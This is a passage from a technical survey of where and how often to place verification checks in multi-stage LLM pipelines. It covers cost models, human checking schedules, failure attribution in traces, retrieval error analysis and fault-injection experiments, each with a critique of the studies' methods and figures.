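The purchasing rule follows from the same equation. Let μ be the share of inputs that are wrong and λ the cost of a wrong output. A better check is worth its extra price if

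extra price ≤ λ × (1 − g) × μ × (increase in ρ).

The right-hand side is the value of the inherited errors that the better check removes. The factor 1 − g appears because catching an inherited error doesn't help if the step then makes a new one.

In the table system, the selector inherits errors on 10% of questions and the writing stage inherits them on 23.5%. A check with ρ = 0.7 would raise final accuracy by 5.7 points if placed before the selector and by 15.6 points if placed before the writing stage. If a wrong final answer costs as much as 20 stage runs, the earlier check is worth adding if it costs at most 1.1 stage runs, and the later one if it costs at most 3.1. The rule favours late positions because inherited errors accumulate along the pipeline. It assumes that every caught error is repaired at no cost and that a check never harms a correct input. Anand and Singh acknowledge that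 a real reviewer may introduce errors of its own.

The rule holds μ fixed, which is reasonable for a single check but wrong for a policy of repeated checks. Running the same check at every step lowers the error rate that later steps inherit, which makes each check less valuable. Policies should therefore be compared by their total costs after the error rate has settled at g/(g + ρ − gρ).

Most of the paper is about which check to use rather than where to put it. The designer can use a cheap check that runs tests, a more expensive independent reviewer, or the most expensive check, which resamples the answer. The tool behind the cheap check sometimes silently degrades, and the designer has a noisy signal of when this happens. In one simulated setting, the degraded tool catches only a fifth as many errors as usual. The best policy there is to use the cheap check until the probability of degradation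 passes about 35%, then switch to resampling. This left 13.7% of outputs wrong, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mixture of checks at the same cost. The policy had no advantage when the signal carried no information or when the same check was best whether or not the tool had degraded.

These are simulations with invented costs and catch rates. The only test with language models used four small tasks and a batch of eight claims. The models got all of them right, so the test could not have shown a benefit. Anand and Singh also say that they do not divide a fixed budget among the roles in a pipeline, which would require deciding how much each role's errors matter.

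*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) traces this trade-off to Lindsay and Bishop, who in 1964 asked how much inspection to do after each stage of a production line. They added the cost of inspection to a penalty for undetected defects and minimised the total by dynamic programming. This method finds the best decision at the last stage for every condition in which a product might arrive there, then works backwards, using the later decisions to choose each earlier one. Raz surveyed the extensions in 1986, including lines with several inspection stations and varying costs, and Tapiero added imperfect inspection and learning in 1987.

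A pipeline of model calls fits this framework well, except that its errors may become harder to detect at later steps. An inspector further down a production line can usually still find a defective part, but a later model call may put a wrong number into a fluent sentence that hides the error.

### How far apart to check a long chain

Suppose a chain has n similar steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and one wrong step spoils everything after it. The system checks its work every k steps and, if a check fails, goes back to the last approved point and repeats all k steps. Checking more often costs more money but leaves less work to redo after an error. Zhao and colleagues calculate the best k for a check that never errs and costs as much as c steps.

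One attempt at a segment costs k + c and succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, so it takes 1/(1 − ε)^k attempts on average. There are n/k segments, which makes the total cost

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)^k.

The first factor falls as k grows, because there are fewer checks to pay for, and the last factor pushes the cost up, because long segments fail more often. Setting the derivative to zero gives

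k* = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/h) − c), where h = −ln(1 − ε).

When errors are rare and checks cost little, this interval is close to √(c/ε). Checks should therefore be about half as frequent if each one costs four times as much, or if the error rate falls to a quarter.

For a chain of 16 steps with ε = 0.049, the formula for T(k) gives these costs:

| Steps between checks | Check costs 1 | Check costs 4 | Check costs 16 |
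|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 2 | 27 | 53 | 159 |
| 4 | 24 | 39 | 98 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 | 38 | 45 | 71 |

In the first column, checking every four steps costs the least, and checking every two or eight steps costs about 10% more. Checking too often is very wasteful when checks are expensive.

Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps on numbers of up to 16 digits. They first estimated the error rate at 4.9%, then fixed their forecasts before running new chains. As forecast, the cheapest intervals between checks at the three prices were 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively. With a check every four steps at a price of 1, the measured cost was 24.2, compared with a forecast of 24.4.

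The formula did well here, but the task suits it unusually well. A program did the checking, and the researchers assigned the costs. The program could also verify a whole segment in a single calculation, because several steps of this arithmetic combine into one expression, which is rarely possible for reasoning in words. Even here, error rates varied sharply along the chain, contrary to the model's assumption. Zhao and colleagues show that this variation has a limited effect, since the expected cost stays between the values of T(k) for the lowest and highest error rates.

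The formula depends on the check having a fixed cost. If a judge has to read every step, so that checking k steps costs v × k, the cost per step is (1 + v)/(1 − ε)^k. This rises with k, so the best interval is a single step. Checking less often saves nothing on checks and raises the cost of each failure. Many checks have both a fixed part (instructions, source documents, the time to start a test environment) and a part that grows with the text. If the fixed part is v and each step adds e, the formula still applies with c = v/(1 + e). With ε = 0.049 and a fixed cost of 4, an additional cost of 1 per step shortens the best interval from 7.1 steps to 5.4.

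In 1974 J. W. Young worked out how often a long computation should save its state in case the machine crashes. The best interval is roughly √(2 × time to save × average time between failures), a rule now known as Young–Daly. If saving takes as long as one step and a failure occurs every 20 steps on average, the rule gives an interval of 6.3 steps. The corresponding approximation for the pipeline, √(c/ε), gives 4.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute the missing factor of 2 to when errors are noticed. A crash is noticed at once and wastes half an interval on average, whereas a wrong step in a pipeline stays hidden until the next check, so the whole interval is lost. Earlier work on supercomputers, where memory can silently corrupt data, had already combined saved states with verification and dropped the factor.

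An imperfect check on every step can be combined with a perfect check at longer intervals. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, 5% of steps go wrong and a perfect check costs 2 units. Used alone, the perfect check should run about every 5 steps, at a total cost of 1.81 per step. If every step also gets an imperfect check that costs 0.2, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.95, their formula has the perfect check run only every 51 steps, and the total falls to 1.41. Running the imperfect check twice on each step, with no perfect check, would cost 1.63 and leave about 6 chains in 1,000 wrong at the example's length of 1,020 steps. The imperfect check has to be very good for the combination to work, though, and its α of 0.01 here is far below the 0.30 in the earlier examples.

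### When the checker is a person

For a person supervising an agent, the scarce resource is time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. Most looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they inspected the steps one by one from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent what to fix, and waited while it repeated the rest.

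The model turns this routine into an expected time. Let i be the last step the user has approved and j the next point at which the agent asks for confirmation. Confirming takes time c, inspecting one step takes d, and redoing one step takes r. V(i) is the shortest expected time from i to the end. Then

T(i, j) = c + P(no error up to j) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [d(m − i) + r(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)],

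where the sum runs over every step m between i + 1 and j. If all is well, the user continues from j. If the first error is at m, the user inspects m − i steps, the agent redoes everything from m to j, and the process continues from the last correct step. The time needed to explain the correction drops out, since the user has to correct every error sooner or later. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible j, and dynamic programming finds it by starting at the end, just as in the factory problem.

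For the three-stage table system with c = d = 1, the best schedule under the equation depends on how much work it takes to redo a stage. If redoing a stage also takes 1, the user should check only at the end. If it takes 5, the user should check after the selector and at the end. If it takes 10, the user should check after every stage.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single confirmation at the end. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people only had to think about the most recent steps.

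The saving depended strongly on when the error occurred. The schedule saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This fits the equation, since an early error that goes unnoticed spoils the most work. The 13.5% average therefore depends on where the researchers placed the errors, which were scripted in advance. The study compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so it supports intermediate checks in general better than it supports the programme's exact placement of them. An evenly spaced schedule might have done as well.

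The model assumes that the user is a perfect verifier, but participants in the first study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, in some cases because they expected the agent to correct itself later. A model with a human α above zero would have to count the work done on top of a wrongly approved step, which this one leaves out.

### Spacing checks to find the faulty stage

Emadi's own result concerns a different task, in which an engineer knows which of many recorded runs failed and wants to find the step that causes the failures. Each later step weakens the evidence. For example, a good and a bad version of step 3 may lead to fairly similar situations at step 4 and nearly identical ones by step 20.

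The model represents this blurring as a number η below 1. Each further step preserves at most a share η of the statistical difference between the two versions, so at most η^d remains after d steps. The number of runs needed to tell the versions apart grows in proportion to 1/η^d. If η = 0.9 and only the final outcome is checked, learning about a step 20 steps from the end takes at least 8 times as many runs as checking that step immediately. With a check 5 steps later, the factor is 1.7.

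The hardest step to judge is the one furthest from the next check. To make that step as easy to judge as possible, m checks should divide a chain of H steps into equal parts, with no gap longer than H/(m + 1), rounded up. This placement does not depend on the steps' error rates.

In a numerical test with 20 steps, three checks and η = 0.9, Emadi compared several schedules:

| Checks after steps | Longest gap | Worst-case error in attributing failures |
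|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 2, 13, 14 (random) | 11 | 0.69 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 14 | 0.77 |
| 14, 16, 18 | 14 | 0.77 |

All four errors equal 1 − 0.9^L, where L is the longest gap. The test therefore confirms the model's arithmetic on artificial chains but adds no evidence that real pipelines blur errors at a constant rate.

When some steps blur the evidence more than others, a greedy rule replaces even spacing. Each step has a length of ln(1/η), and the number of available runs limits the total length of each gap. Starting from the first step, the designer places each check as late as this limit allows. Emadi proves that no other schedule meets the limit with fewer checks. In an example with 50 customer contacts, where the early ones blur the evidence far more than the rest, one check after the sixteenth contact is enough. Noisy checks use up part of the permitted length, so they have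 to be closer together.

The checks in Emadi's model only record what happened. They never stop a run, send work back or repair anything, so this theorem doesn't justify spacing gates evenly in a live pipeline. The checks lower the final error rate only if somebody later uses the records to improve the faulty stage. Running them on a sample of logged runs would be enough for that purpose and wouldn't delay users.

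### Why the models disagree

If every stage and every check costs 1, the models lead to different advice for the same three-stage system:

| Model | What it minimises | Best place for a check |
|---|---|---|
| One imperfect gate with retries | Wrong final answers | On the whole result |
| Anand and Singh | Price of checks plus cost of errors | Between selection and writing |
| Zhao and colleagues | Work needed to get a right answer | On the whole result |
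| Zhou and colleagues | The user's time | At the end |
| Emadi | Runs needed to judge the hardest stage | After generation or after selection, equally |

Some of the disagreement comes from the cost of a check. Under Zhao and colleagues' cost accounting, if a perfect check costs 1 unit, the total is 5.5 units with one check at the end and 6.7 with a check after every stage. If the check costs 0.2 units, the totals are 4.4 and 4.0, so checking after every stage becomes cheaper. Zhou and colleagues' schedule changes in the same way when redoing a stage becomes slower.

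The rest comes from the objectives, and changing the prices would not remove it. Emadi's rule ignores how often each stage fails, so it justifies putting the extra check after generation or after selection equally well. The selector is the best single stage to gate because of those failure rates. Anand and Singh's model cannot represent a check on the finished sentence, because its checks apply only to what a stage receives from earlier stages. Zhao and colleagues assume a perfect check, which rejects every wrong answer, so all their schedules have a final error rate of zero and differ only in how much work they take.

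Two reasonable objectives can conflict within one system. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) studies which agents a limited number of correctors should hold to the truth in a network where agents influence one another. Adding correctors one at a time, always where the gain is largest, achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement in a measure of the network's coherence. But the paper also gives an example in which a placement that improves coherence increases the average squared error of the agents' beliefs.

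A designer who wants fewer wrong final answers should therefore start with the calculation for imperfect gates and use the other models for the questions they were built to answer. That calculation needs a value of α for each candidate position, measured on the errors that reach it. Raising α at the end from 0.30 to 0.70 moved the best gate from the whole result to an earlier stage. The formulas for checking intervals and user confirmations cannot account for this effect because both assume a checker that is never wrong.

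## Error analyses of failed runs

The placement calculations start from each stage's error rate. In a real system, developers have to work out these rates from run records, usually beginning with those that ended in a wrong answer.

The record of a run, called a trace, lists every stage's input and output in order. An analyst who knows the right answer reads the trace from the start and marks the first output that is wrong given its input. In the 124% example, the pool still contained two correct programs, so the analyst marks the selector's output. Repeating this over many failed runs gives a count of first errors for each stage. However, a correct output at the marked stage might not have saved the run, because a later stage could still have failed. To test this, the analyst replaces the wrong output with a correct one, reruns the remaining stages and checks the final answer.

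Two early uses of this substitution test were on small fixed pipelines. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) applied it to chains of model calls that answer questions about research papers. *gTBLS* (2024) applied it to a system that turns text into tables by working out the headers and then filling in each cell. If the cell-filling stage receives the correct headers, any remaining errors in the cells come from that stage.

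### When the stage with most errors is the wrong one to fix

Suppose the table system gets an extra stage at the front, which describes each column and its unit. The model that writes the programs sees both the description and the table, but the writing stage learns the unit only from the description. A hundred runs turn out as follows:

| Runs | Description | Selected program | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
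| 62 | right | right | right |
| 14 | wrong about a column | right | right |
| 12 | wrong about a column | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong unit | right | wrong |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong |

The description is wrong in 30 runs and the program in 20. The description is also the first error in 16 of the 24 failures. But when the analyst supplies correct descriptions and reruns the rest of the pipeline, only 6 failures disappear, and accuracy rises from 76% to 82%. These 6 are the 4 with a wrong unit and 2 of the 12 that also had a wrong program. In the other 10, the program still adds up the total row, an error unrelated to the description. Supplying the correct program instead fixes 20 runs and brings accuracy to 96%.

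Error counts are misleading here because later stages work around 14 of the wrong descriptions, and because 10 failures contain two separate mistakes but only the earlier one is marked.

Substitution has its own bias. It attributes too many failures to late stages, because a correct program also removes any errors caused by the description. Replacing the final sentence with a correct one would fix every failure and reveal nothing about the writing stage. It is fairer to add correct outputs one stage at a time, starting with the earliest. Correct descriptions raise accuracy from 76% to 82%, and adding correct programs raises it to 100%, so the description accounts for 6 points and the program for 18.

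### Which step counts as the cause

Failure attribution is the search for the step responsible for a failed run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error causes the system to fail, but researchers have formalized this idea in different ways.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, blame a failed run on the earliest decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if the run would succeed once that mistake was corrected and all later actions were adjusted to be correct too. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, also correct one step, but their definition lets the later steps run again and make errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point from which no continuation could succeed. If a later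 verifier was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame the verifier.

Read literally, these definitions divide the 24 failures in the example very differently:

| Definition | Failures due to the description | Failures due to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps become correct (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | 16 | 8 |
| Later steps run again (Liu and colleagues) | 6 | 18 |
| No continuation could succeed (Chen and colleagues) | 4 | 20 |

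The definition with a rerun is the most useful for placing gates, because a gate corrects one output and the pipeline then continues with all its other weaknesses unchanged. Chen and colleagues' definition is better for finding existing gates that don't work.

The annotators of these three datasets mostly applied the definitions by judgement. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes an exception, AgenTracer, whose developers trained a small model on runs labelled by replaying them with changes and by planting faults.

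### Sorting failures by kind

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures by type rather than by where they occurred. They closely analyzed 150 traces and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: system design flaws, misalignment between agents, and faulty task verification. They also built a model-based annotator that agreed closely with human annotators, and published more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks.

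Such a taxonomy helps a designer decide what a verifier should look for, and Ro and colleagues used its frequencies in their fault-injection experiments. It helps less in deciding where to put the verifier. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that its labels apply to whole runs. A high count of verification failures means that checking was often poor or missing, but it doesn't show which stage the check should follow.

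### How well people and models find the step

Even experts find this work slow and uncertain. Three of them spent 84 hours labeling the 184 failures in Who&When, the dataset by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. Liu and colleagues report that their annotators initially agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases, though the annotators worked with suggestions drafted by a model, which may have increased their agreement. Chen and colleagues report initial agreement of 0.64 on the step, compared with 0.72 on the responsible agent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

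In et al. found much more disagreement when three experts independently judged every step in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged only 16.2%, and only one expert flagged 56.1%. Experts can differ over which route a correct run would have taken, such as whether the system should have searched the web before writing code. The figures also look worse because these experts could flag any number of steps, so they could disagree about minor ones, while the annotators in the other studies named a single step.

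Models do worse than people at naming the step:

| Study | Failed runs | Best accuracy for the agent | Best accuracy for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 443 | not tested | 41.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The two figures for Who&When come from different methods. GPT-4o identified the agent most accurately when given the whole log at once, but it then found the right step only 8.7% of the time, below the 11.6% expected from random guessing. Giving it the log one step at a time raised step accuracy to 14.2%.

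The rows are hard to compare because the studies used different data. Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models agreed, so their remaining cases are harder than usual. All three studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better, though better models would not settle the cases on which experts disagree.

When Chen and colleagues gave a model only each agent's outputs, it found the faulty step in 17% of cases. Adding the inputs and the system's configuration raised this to 30%, and letting the model rerun parts of the system raised it to 33%. These results are a reason to record what each stage received as well as what it produced.

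In and colleagues blame the low scores partly on benchmarks that accept only one step as correct. They instead had models rank the suspicious steps and compared the ranking with the experts' votes. On hand-built systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for random rankings, and a mix of models from different families reached 0.50. This measure is reasonable for a designer who wants a shortlist of places to test, but it rewards finding steps that look wrong to experts, and correcting such a step may not rescue the run. A single judge may also be unreliable. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges can disagree on the detailed cause of a failure even with identical inputs.

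To place gates, a designer needs error totals over many runs, and these can be right even when many individual labels are wrong. On the hand-built system in Who&When, all three prompting methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. But totals are reliable only if the labelling mistakes roughly cancel out. When Chen and colleagues tested a model on runs of Magentic-One, a system with a central planner, it identified the step where the failure began in 8% of cases when that step was in the first third of the run and in 52% when it was in the last third. Most of Magentic-One's failures begin early, so an automated count could attribute too many of them to later steps and lead a designer to place gates too late.

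### Rules for retrieval systems

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, measured this kind of bias in a four-stage pipeline. The system cuts documents into passages (chunking), finds passages that resemble the question (retrieval), reorders them and keeps the best (reranking), and writes an answer (generation). For each wrong answer, an automatic procedure works backwards:

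1. If the generator received enough of the relevant passages, the error belongs to generation.
2. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped relevant passages that the retriever had found, it belongs to reranking.
3. Otherwise, a model checks whether the question's key concepts appear in the relevant passages. If they don't, the cutting removed necessary context, and the error belongs to chunking.
4. Any remaining error belongs to retrieval.

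The procedure requires knowing which passages are relevant, so it works on test sets but not on live questions. Leung and colleagues labeled 377 errors with the earliest stage that went wrong, and the procedure matched their labels for 57.8% of them.

| Stage | Errors according to people | Errors according to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 77 | 83 |
| Retrieval | 161 | 127 |
| Reranking | 46 | 45 |
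| Generation | 93 | 122 |

Many of the individual disagreements between the rules and the human labels cancel in the totals, but the rules' bias towards generation remains. Retrieval leads generation by 68 errors in the human labels but by only 5 under the rules. On the full set of 832 errors, the rules assign more to generation (272) than to retrieval (262). A designer with only these automatic counts might choose the wrong stage for a gate.

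Repeating the analysis doesn't remove a bias like this. To sort the errors into finer types, the team had a model classify each one ten times. All ten answers agreed for 388 of the 832 errors, but the chosen type matched the human label only 40.3% of the time.

In response, the team cut documents at sentence boundaries, retrieved more passages and passed more of them to the generator. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. Errors fell from 239 to 88 in chunking, from 262 to 130 in retrieval and from 59 to 28 in reranking, but rose from 272 to 288 in generation. Some questions probably got past the improved stages and then failed in generation, like the runs with two mistakes in the example above.

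This is good evidence that error analysis can guide improvements, even with imperfect labels. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the team made them all at the same time. The changes also improved the existing stages rather than adding gates.

### Errors introduced and repaired by each role

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) avoided much of the guesswork in locating errors by using multiple-choice questions and having every stage give an answer. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the problem with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviews the result. Comparing the three answers with the key shows which stage introduced or corrected an error. The study is about software agents, but its 673 questions cover logic and school exams as well as programming. Barrak ran them through eight combinations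 of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the exam questions, the planner was wrong 7.4% of the time with Gemini, 13.4% with Claude and 40.5% with GPT-4o. Barrak concludes that the planner most influences whether the pipeline fails. The method favors this conclusion because it counts the error as the planner's whenever all three answers are wrong, even if the executor would have failed with a good plan.

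Many of the planner's errors also did not lead to a wrong final answer. In the two pipelines that began with GPT-4o, the planner was wrong in 213 of 526 runs on exam questions, but only 84 runs ended with a wrong answer, so the later stages must have corrected at least 129 of the planner's errors. The choice of later models mattered too. GPT-4o filled all three roles in 60 of the 84 failed runs, while Claude was the executor and Gemini the critic in the other 24.

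Barrak also reports how often the later roles repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a correct one:

| Model | Executor repairs | Executor spoils | Critic repairs | Critic spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

A critic that can change the answer is a gate, and its net benefit is the share of answers it repairs minus the share of right answers it makes wrong, with both taken over the same runs. This is 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o, 2.4 for Gemini and 1.1 for Claude. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because the rates appear to include runs where the answer was already right, and a model that follows a strong planner has little to repair. Claude worked as executor after the error-prone GPT-4o planner in one of its three pipelines, while Gemini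 never did. Barrak describes the rates as aggregated over all experiments, but they match whole numbers of runs on the exam questions alone (10.01% is 79 out of 789), so they appear to cover only that benchmark.

### Finding an error and repairing it

So far, substituting a correct output has both found the error and repaired it. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps. It uses 154 questions about tables with flaws such as missing values, impossible values and inconsistent formats. Human reviewers identified each flaw that could affect the answer and decided whether to correct the value or drop the row. The models then answered each question using the original table, a table with the bad cells marked, and a table with the repairs already made.

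| Model | Original | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus, running code | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, running code | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, running code | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |
| Qwen Plus, no code | 16.2% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, no code | 35.7% | 31.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no code | 18.8% | 22.7% | 37.0% |

Marking the errors is equivalent to having a perfect verifier that passes its input on with a warning. For models that could run code, marking added 8 to 11 points, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true gain could be zero. Repairing the errors added another 39 to 59 points. Even a perfect gate would therefore capture little of the benefit here if it only warned.

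How much a repair helps also depends on the stages after it. Without code, the models got at most 67.5% right from repaired tables, so the remaining errors must come from misreading the table or miscalculating. An analyst who ran the substitution test only on the system without code would greatly underestimate how much clean tables help once the calculation is reliable.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't depend on human repairs. A model inspects the table five times, with the rows in a different order each time, because it misses more errors near the top. A second stage checks the reported errors, repairs what it can and answers the question. Across the five inspections, Qwen Plus found every relevant row in 111 of 141 cases, but the final answer was wrong in 39 of those 111. With the same error reports but less detailed instructions for handling them, 54 were wrong.

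Across all 313 questions in the benchmark, this method raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points over a model that only ran code. Qwen Plus gained 10.9 points, whereas human repairs to the original tables had added 51 points on the smaller set of questions. The two sets differ, but the gap is too large to use the gain from perfect repairs to predict how much a real system would gain.

### From a promising stage to a working gate

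The same gap between substitution and a real gate appears in the four-stage example, where substituting correct programs rescued 20 of 100 runs. The selector gate from the first section (α = 0.20, β = 0.95, and a second choice that is right half the time) would save 8 of those 20 runs but lose about 2 others by rejecting correct programs. The net gain would be about 6 runs instead of 20.

Failed runs show which wrong outputs the gate needs to catch, but estimating β requires correct outputs, most of which come from successful runs. False alarms can be common. In the imperfect-tables study, the five inspections by Qwen Plus reported an error in 10 of the 13 cases where no row needed attention.

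Error analysis can therefore identify candidate places for a gate, but only a test with the verifier running there can show whether it lowers the final error rate. Substituting correct outputs is more conclusive when it fixes few runs. In the example, even perfect descriptions would fix only 6 runs in 100, so a designer can rule out an expensive gate on the description without building one.

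## Experiments that inject errors and follow them downstream

In a fault-injection experiment, a researcher corrupts one stage of a working pipeline, lets the later stages run, and compares the result with an undisturbed run of the same task. The researcher knows where the error began, whereas analysts of failed runs have to infer it.

Two such experiments have led to conflicting advice about whether to check the last stage first or to check early. Ro and colleagues corrupted every stage in turn, while Singh and Pawar planted wrong numbers only after the first stage. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams set up their experiments.

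### Corrupting every stage in turn

Ro and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, used three types of fault:

| Fault | What the researchers change | What it imitates | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt replacement | The stage's instructions | Misunderstanding the task or role | 28.6% |
| Context dropping | Some or all of the history from earlier stages | Lost information | 18.7% |
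| Output replacement | The stage's output | Faulty reasoning or broken code | 52.7% |

The weights are the relative frequencies of these failures in the traces that Cemri and colleagues classified, excluding verification and control-flow failures.

A stage's influence score is the average loss in final accuracy over many faults drawn according to these weights. Suppose that replacing a stage's prompt lowers final accuracy by 20 points, dropping its context lowers it by 10 and replacing its output lowers it by 40. The stage's score is then 0.286 × 20 + 0.187 × 10 + 0.527 × 40, or 28.7 points.

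The team produced over 15,000 traces by doing this for more than 100 workflows that an LLM planner had designed for reasoning, maths and programming tasks. Faults in the last stage did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Among the stages in between, those that combine many inputs had the most influence. The number of later stages a stage feeds hardly mattered.

The last stage ranks first partly because of the method. More than half of the faults replace a stage's output, and the last stage's output is the final answer, so no later stage can repair it. The score also leaves out how often each stage errs without injected faults. Suppose a fault causes a loss of 90 points in the last stage and 40 in a middle one, but the last stage errs on 2% of tasks and the middle one on 20%. A gate that caught all of a stage's own errors could then recover about 1.8 points at the last stage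 and 8 at the middle one.

The placement rule uses only the shape of the workflow, so it also works for workflows that a planner composes at run time. Given k verifiers, it places one at the last stage, the next at the first stage, and the rest at the stages in between, starting with those that have the most inputs. For example, suppose one stage plans, three search separately, a fifth merges their results, a sixth calculates and a seventh writes the answer. With three verifiers, the rule places them at the writing, planning and merging stages.

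Ro and colleagues compared this rule with random and evenly spaced placement, using the same budget and the same method for choosing the type of verifier, so only the positions differed. The rule consistently gave higher final accuracy. This is good evidence that position matters, but both alternatives are weak baselines. Random placement of two verifiers in a seven-stage workflow covers the last stage only 29% of the time, while the rule always covers it. Much of the rule's advantage could come from always verifying the last stage, and a comparison with a single verifier there would have shown how much.

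The complete system, Sherlock, raised accuracy by 18.3% on average over the same workflows without verification. That figure covers more than placement. A trained selector picks one of several verifier types for each stage, and one type has a 70-billion-parameter model criticise the work of the 8-billion-parameter model that runs the stages. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's help. (Sherlock also lets later stages start while a check is running, which affects delay.)

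### Following 346 wrong numbers

In a workshop paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Singh and Pawar used the four-stage financial pipeline from the first section. Its agents are a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, and only the researcher sees the company filings.

The team ran 140 questions from FinanceBench, a benchmark based on real filings. After the researcher finished, a program altered two or three of its figures per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then examined the output of every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers in the text with a set of reference values.

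| Output of | GPT-4o | Number checker | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop comes when the analyst turns raw figures into growth rates and ratios. Singh and Pawar conclude that each transformation makes errors harder to detect, almost irreversibly. By their count, 82 errors (23.7%) reached the final report undetected.

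These percentages are shares of all 346 errors, but some of the 82 "undetected" errors may no longer have been in the text, since condensing an analysis into a short report leaves out some figures. In a later run with a different model and no gates, the planted numbers were present in 96.8% of cases after the first stage, 92.2% after the second, 65.9% after the third and 60.7% at the end.

The first experiment's results limit how much this could matter. If the detections were genuine, at least 76.3% of the errors were still in the final report in some form. GPT-4o found 50.9% of the full set, so it found between 51% and 67% of the errors that remained. Its detection rate at the start was 72%, so the drop was perhaps only five percentage points instead of 21. The false-accept rate at the end would then be between 0.33 and 0.49. In the earlier three-stage example, this range puts the accuracy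 of a final gate between 84% and 88%, with the 83.8% calculated there at the low end.

"Irreversibly" is also too strong, because in 23 cases both detectors stopped detecting an error at one stage and at least one of them detected it again later.

Detection also depended on the type of number. In a separate test on the researcher's output, four models without sources found 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A judge without sources can catch only errors that look implausible. A large shift in a percentage often looks absurd, whereas a company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher.

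### Gates at every handoff and a check at the end

For the main comparison, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no check. The second had a number-matching program after the last agent, and this program could report errors but not correct them. The third had the same kind of program at each of the three handoffs, where it attached corrections to wrong figures before the next agent read them.

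| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Here, gates at the handoffs removed almost three quarters of the errors that would otherwise have reached the reader. Singh and Pawar go further and argue that timing alone explains the difference from the end check, because the tools were the same.

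Besides timing, the handoff version differed from the end-check version in having three gates instead of one, and only its gates could correct errors. The end check could only report them, so its results were bound to match those of the version with no check, apart from variation between runs, and they did. The comparison therefore shows that reporting an error doesn't remove it, which would be true at any point in the pipeline.

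A fair test of timing would let the end gate correct the report. After the fourth stage, the number checker found 67.1% of all planted errors, or between 67% and 88% of those still in the text. If an end gate had removed that share of the 60.7% of planted errors that survived without checks, 7% to 20% of all planted errors would have been left, compared with 16.2% for the three handoff gates. This estimate is rough because the detection rates come from a pipeline with a different model, but it gives no reason to expect timing to make a difference of 42 points.

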